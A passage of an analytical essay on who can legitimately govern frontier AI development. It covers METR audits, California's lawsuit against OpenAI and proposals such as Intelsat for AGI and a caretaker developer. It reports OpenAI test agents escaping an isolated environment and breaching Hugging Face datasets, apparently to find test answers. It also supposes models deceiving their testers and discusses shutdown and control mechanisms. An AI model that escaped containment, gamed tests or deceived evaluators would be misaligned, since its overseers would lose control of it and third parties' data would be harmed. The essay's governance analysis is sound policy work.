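The British parliament's business committee could not get the full report either. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the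 company was still assessing. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should use its legal power to demand the full report. Congress could probably get it, but a foreign parliament has far less leverage over an American company.

METR could inspect and publish, but it could not impose a penalty, and its access depends on Anthropic. Anthropic has promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Ending METR's access after making those commitments would embarrass Anthropic, which would hurt it while it still needs customers and the government's goodwill.

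### California's case against OpenAI

The state of California has stronger legal powers. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's figures of about 700 agents and an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test and had gained access to five customer datasets.

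Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The attorney general had served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, on 30 September. British MPs, by contrast, wrote Anthropic a letter and did not get what they wanted.

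OpenAI disputes being portrayed as reckless. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. He also said that since July OpenAI had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every major company has identified the problem, that is a good argument for rules that apply to all of them, but it does not show that OpenAI's own tests were safe. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

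The lawsuit rests on a law against unfair business practices and on the idea that dangerous AI development is a public nuisance, like a factory that pollutes the air. Both apply to businesses that don't claim to act for humanity. California could therefore hold OpenAI accountable without settling whether the company is a trustee, and a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

The fines might be trivial for OpenAI or enormous, depending on what a court counts as one violation. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted a million users who had each relied on a misleading promise. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged violations.

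Bonta's lawsuit accuses both the company and the foundation that was supposed to oversee its safety, which is awkward for the structure that the attorneys general approved in 2025. The attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented it. The foundation's safety committee would have had to notice the weak testing procedures beforehand and demand better ones.

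Other states have acted too. The Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June, claiming that OpenAI and Altman concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT aggressively. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of attorneys general who demanded more openness after the July attack. With so many independent officials, a developer cannot escape scrutiny by befriending one of them. California has a reason to be lenient, since one of the promises it obtained in 2025 was that OpenAI would stay in the state. But all of these officials answer to American voters. Someone in Kenya would benefit if a court made OpenAI's tests safer, but could not make any of these officials bring a case.

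### Who appointed them and who could remove them

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the trustee? | OpenAI's founders wrote the mission, and the foundation's directors choose their successors | Anthropic wrote the purpose and chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
| Who can see? | State investigators with a subpoena, and the public when OpenAI publishes | METR, though Anthropic can redact its reports |
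| Who can sue over the mission? | The attorneys general, some shareholders and perhaps donors | Some shareholders, and the company itself can enforce the trust |
| Who can remove those in charge? | The foundation can remove the company's directors | The trust can remove most directors, but founders and employees can overrule it |

Nobody outside either company appointed its trustee, though two American officials did impose conditions on OpenAI. Each company also wrote the mission its trustee is supposed to protect.

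Both companies say they act for humanity, but only their shareholders can sue them for neglecting it. Both are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which says that directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Shareholders can sue to make the directors balance profit against that benefit if they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A translator who lost her job to Anthropic's models therefore could not sue the company, though an investor with a large enough stake could. If Lord Justice Millett was right that a trust requires rights that its beneficiaries can enforce, neither company is humanity's trustee in the ordinary legal sense.

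The power to remove leaders has had one serious test. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

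The directors explained their reasons badly, and employees may have had good grounds for taking Altman's side. Many also owned shares whose value would have collapsed with the company. Whoever was right, a board answerable only to its mission could not keep the chief executive out once the staff, the investors and the main supplier of computing power wanted him back. Anthropic's trustees might face the same difficulty removing a popular founder, and employees there would have formal votes and could also threaten to resign.

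Once AI did most of the research, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing that the staff would leave with him. Its ability to enforce the dismissal would then depend on who controlled the passwords and the data centres.

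## One developer compared with the alternatives

A dominant developer would lack the strong competitor that OpenAI and Anthropic each have, and so far that has counted against it. But Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution partly by comparing it with the feasible alternatives, and every realistic way of building transformative AI would give a few people a great deal of power. A single developer might still be legitimate if the other arrangements were worse.

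### The case for a single developer

Suppose two companies have almost finished training models that could take over most of their research. Each discovers that its model sometimes deceives its testers, and each would need six months to find out why. If only one of them stops, the other will get ahead, so both may patch the problem in a week and carry on. A developer with a year's lead could spend six months investigating and still be six months ahead.

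William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable at that stage. A developer without competitors could also work on useful applications before dangerous ones, and refuse to build the most dangerous ones.

Having a single developer would also give thieves fewer places to steal a model from. If three companies each had a 10% chance of having their model stolen, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With a single developer whose security was equally good, the chance would be 10%.

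The heads of the leading companies accept part of this argument, though each can slow only their own company. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that the industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly agreed.

### Why Forethought leans against it

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project, closely tied to the US government, with several competing ones. It finds most of the arguments for a merger weaker than they look.

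A merger would end the race between Western companies, but teams inside the merged project might still race each other. Governments could instead slow separate companies through regulation. Competition can also make AI safer. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race towards superintelligence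 as well as towards better practices. He also considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate.

Merging the West's chips and researchers might lengthen its lead over China, which would allow a longer pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects. If the Western merger extended a seven-month lead to twelve months and the Chinese merger then cut it by six, the West would have a six-month lead, one month shorter than before. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

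A single project could spend more on security and would get the government's help, but it would also be a more attractive target. In the example of the three companies, the single project would lose its whole advantage if earlier or more determined attacks raised its risk from 10% to 27%. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

Forethought worries most that a sole Western project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to a few people. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The president could also work much more closely with one project than with five, which would make the president and the project less independent of each other.

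Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and a law could stop the project from lobbying or buying media companies. However, a government can repeal such a law more easily than a company can get rid of its competitors.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising development would probably do more harm than good, but it calls this very uncertain. One reason for doubt is that the answer depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose that centralising would cut that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would then do net harm if the risk of losing control is 10%, because it would remove only 2 points of risk, but net good if the risk is 30%, because it would remove 6.

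Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate has more reason to want a single project.

Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

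### Bostrom's open global investment

Under the model in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), one or more ordinary companies would build AGI, and people all over the world could own them. A full version would have these parts:

- **Public shares.** Anyone could buy shares, including the governments of rival countries, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
- **Several classes of vote.** In Bostrom's illustration, different shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Everyone could buy the first kind. The company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, and give some of the most powerful to founders and other important parties.
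- **The law of the host state.** The country where the company is based, probably the United States, could ban an unsafe product or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.
- **Assets abroad.** The company would put some of its data centres in other countries, so that its host could not seize everything.

Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better. If the aim were to have a single company, the host state could subsidise it, let it buy its competitors and limit any remaining competitors' access to chips.

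The model relies on property law because that law is older and better tested than any organisation governments might invent for AGI. Politicians and rich people in many countries would own shares, so they would lose money if the host state seized the company. A rival state that owned a fifth of the company would also have less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough to make China give up its own projects, since the United States might still refuse to sell China the best AI.

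Bostrom also argues that worldwide ownership would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population, owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership today is 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so than the national project would be.

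This comparison is fair for profits but less fair for control. If 10,000 of a company's 1 million shares carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one, the owners of that 1% of shares have 91% of the votes. Anthropic's listing in November moved the world a little closer to Bostrom's model by letting the public buy shares, but the founders' single share still carries a majority of votes on most matters.

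Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks which realistic alternative would give them more. Charities or governments could also buy shares for them. These points are a reasonable defence of the model as the best available, but shareholders still cannot authorise a company to make decisions for a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares.

Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence. He expects people to need new forms of government after that and hopes AI will help them choose.

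### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill proposes that governments build AGI together. He borrows from Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States began with a majority of votes and agreed to renegotiate later.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Most of them either already share intelligence with the United States or make things that the chip industry cannot do without. Taiwan also fits that description, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it more likely that China will join later. The founders would divide the ownership as follows:

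| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Countries, companies and individuals that buy in later | 23% |

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

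The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The founders together have 67% of the shares, barely more than two-thirds. If Britain refused, the United States would probably need support from countries outside the founding group.

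But companies and individuals that bought shares would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the organisation counted only the remaining votes, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States would then have a two-thirds majority on its own, and only the requirement for the founders' separate consent would restrain it. The voting rule in MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement, so a final treaty would need to restore it.

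Other measures would make it harder for the United States to take the AI for itself. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could use it.

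Countries outside the organisation would be in good standing if they did not train such models without permission or attack its members. Countries in good standing could buy cheap but restricted access to AI, trade in products made with it, and receive a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10%, with half divided equally and half by population. Nigeria, which has nearly 3% of the world's people, would get roughly 0.17% of the profits.

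Countries not in good standing could not take part in any AI-related trade. Many governments would therefore accept the terms only because refusing would ruin them, and acceptance under that pressure hardly counts as consent.

MacAskill hopes that the United States would join to share the cost, secure its supply of chips and attract foreign researchers. If it hesitated, the other countries could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to build their own AGI. A government that expected to lose all its power to an American AGI might be willing to carry out these threats, though they may sound far-fetched today.

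### Ruling people the coalition does not represent

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. If their project gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would make decisions for the rest as well. Its membership is, in the plan's words, "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

Forethought gives several reasons to accept something short of global democracy. Americans would probably not give up enough power for a global democracy, and insisting on one might lead them to build AGI alone. Even a global democracy would give no vote to most of those affected, who are future people, animals or digital minds. Most of the gain in the diversity of views comes from replacing a dictator with a large electorate. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending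 the vote from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

Forethought's most controversial reason is about what people outside the coalition want. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people said that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

The argument about American consent is the best of these. It gives people a reason to prefer the coalition to a purely American project, but not a duty to obey the coalition. The argument about multiplication has the odd implication that adding nine advisers to a lone dictator would matter as much as giving the vote to more than seven billion people, because both multiply the number of people represented by ten.

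The survey is a reason to be careful about giving authoritarian governments power over AGI, but not a reason to exclude democracies such as India, Brazil and France from the founders. These countries could buy shares later, but the founders would already have written the rules. Admitting more democracies would make the coalition more representative without giving any dictator a vote, although it would also make secrets harder to keep.

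MacAskill still worries about slow decisions and concentrated power, and thinks that well-regulated private companies might do better on both.

### Several developers under agreed limits

Developers themselves have asked for outside limits several times this year. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called in June for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading projects and slow them down when safety work needed time to catch up. They also wrote that a small number of institutions should not control most of AI's capability and profits.

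In September Jakub Pachocki went further, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI's policy chief called for binding American law and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane admitted that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

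On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They want society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but give it no procedure for deciding.

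OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. Pachocki had already published OpenAI's figures and suggested that each company adopt common limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Such a limit would miss much of what makes a model capable, because perplexity measures a model only after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems and write code by getting rewards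 for success. Companies could also game the limit easily, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this gap. Among models with freely downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models. If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure about, a strict cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A company that would otherwise have gained 20 points a year on Epoch AI's index would still gain about 10.

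With a better measure, a common limit might be quite effective at preventing dominance, because the leading developer would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. Agreement is therefore probably easiest now, while OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level. Forethought suggested shortening a lead another way, by making the leading developer sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

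Both companies have already slowed down a little on their own. In September, by its own account, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had escaped from its test environment. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These pauses show only that a company can slow down for a few weeks without an agreement.

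According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks that only a halt would be safe, and compares Anthropic's plan to driving slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

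Voluntary limits also leave each company to police itself, because outside evaluators such as METR have no power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to start by publishing the name of a person who can stop a dangerous system and saying whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. A company could do this next week without waiting for its competitors. This would not restrain a determined company, but the company would find it much harder to claim afterwards that nobody had been responsible.

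### The same questions for all four

| | One developer | Open global investment | Intelsat for AGI | Several developers under limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who authorises it?** | The developer, its owners and perhaps its home state | Shareholders and the host state | Member governments, by treaty | Parliaments, or only the developers if the limits are voluntary |
| **Who benefits?** | Whomever the developer chooses, and anyone who can use what it publishes | Shareholders, customers and the host state's taxpayers | Investors, members and countries in good standing | Customers, through competition, and people whom the limits protect |
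| **Who can stop it?** | Its home state, while that state is stronger | The host state, and other states if they hold shutdown keys | The founders | Regulators, if the law lets them |
| **What if it wins a decisive lead?** | The developer decides what happens next | The main voters and the host state decide | The members decide, and the United States has most of the power | The limits have failed, and the winner is now a sole developer |

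Intelsat for AGI has the best claim to authority over its members' citizens, because their elected governments would create it. Having several developers under limits would spread power most widely, but only if a government or treaty enforced the limits. None of the four options is satisfactory for people outside the countries in charge once someone has a decisive lead.

A single developer's main advantage is that, with no close competitor, it can pause without being overtaken. An international project with a monopoly would have the same advantage, so a developer that appointed itself trustee would need another one. The most plausible is speed, because governments might take years to negotiate a treaty, and a company could win a decisive lead before they finished.

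### A single developer as temporary caretaker

A developer in that position could not safely publish its model if criminals could use it to design a plague. It would have to look after the model until someone with a better claim could take over.

French and German law allow someone to mend an absent neighbour's roof without permission if rain is pouring through it. The person who mends it must do what the neighbour would want, tell the neighbour as soon as possible and account for what they did. They can usually recover their costs, but they may not add another floor or move in. By analogy, a developer might legitimately stop others from releasing a catastrophic weapon and keep essential services running, but it could not use the emergency to redistribute the world's wealth or settle who owns the resources of space.

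Some decisions could not wait. For example, the caretaker would have to train some values into its AI, and those values might influence everything that followed. In such cases, it should choose the option its successor could most easily reverse.

The promise to leave would also need a date that the caretaker could not move. MacAskill's interim treaty would last until 2045 or five years after AGI arrived, whichever came sooner, and a committee of experts could decide whether AGI had arrived. A caretaker would control much of the evidence such a committee needed, so a fixed date would be safer.

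Others would need the power to enforce that date. Bostrom describes data centres that keep running only while enough countries regularly send them signed messages. Suppose nine countries hold keys. If the data centres need four messages to keep running, it takes six refusals to stop them, but if they need seven, it takes only three.

Bostrom meant this device to protect investors from the host state, so he suggested that stopping the data centres should take two-thirds of the countries. The stricter rule would be better for a caretaker, because the caretaker would have to keep winning consent instead of merely avoiding widespread opposition. But any three countries could then threaten a shutdown to get something else they wanted.

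The threat of a shutdown also becomes less credible as people depend more on the AI. If hospitals and power stations would fail within hours without it, nine governments might renew the caretaker's term every month even if they were angry. The successor would therefore need its own trained staff, working data centres and a protected copy of the model before the term ended. It could rehearse by running part of the system for a week each year while the caretaker stood aside. A failed rehearsal would reveal problems while there was still time to fix them.

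Finally, the caretaker's leaders should gain nothing by staying in charge. A contract could pay their costs and a fixed fee, so that a tenth year earned them no more than the first. It could also protect them from punishment for honest mistakes, since rulers who expect to go to prison have a strong reason not to leave.

Other governments would have to secure all these terms before the developer became stronger than they were. A developer that really meant to leave would give up fairly little by agreeing early. If it refused while others could still insist, they would have good reason to doubt that it would leave later, and to stop it from getting further ahead.
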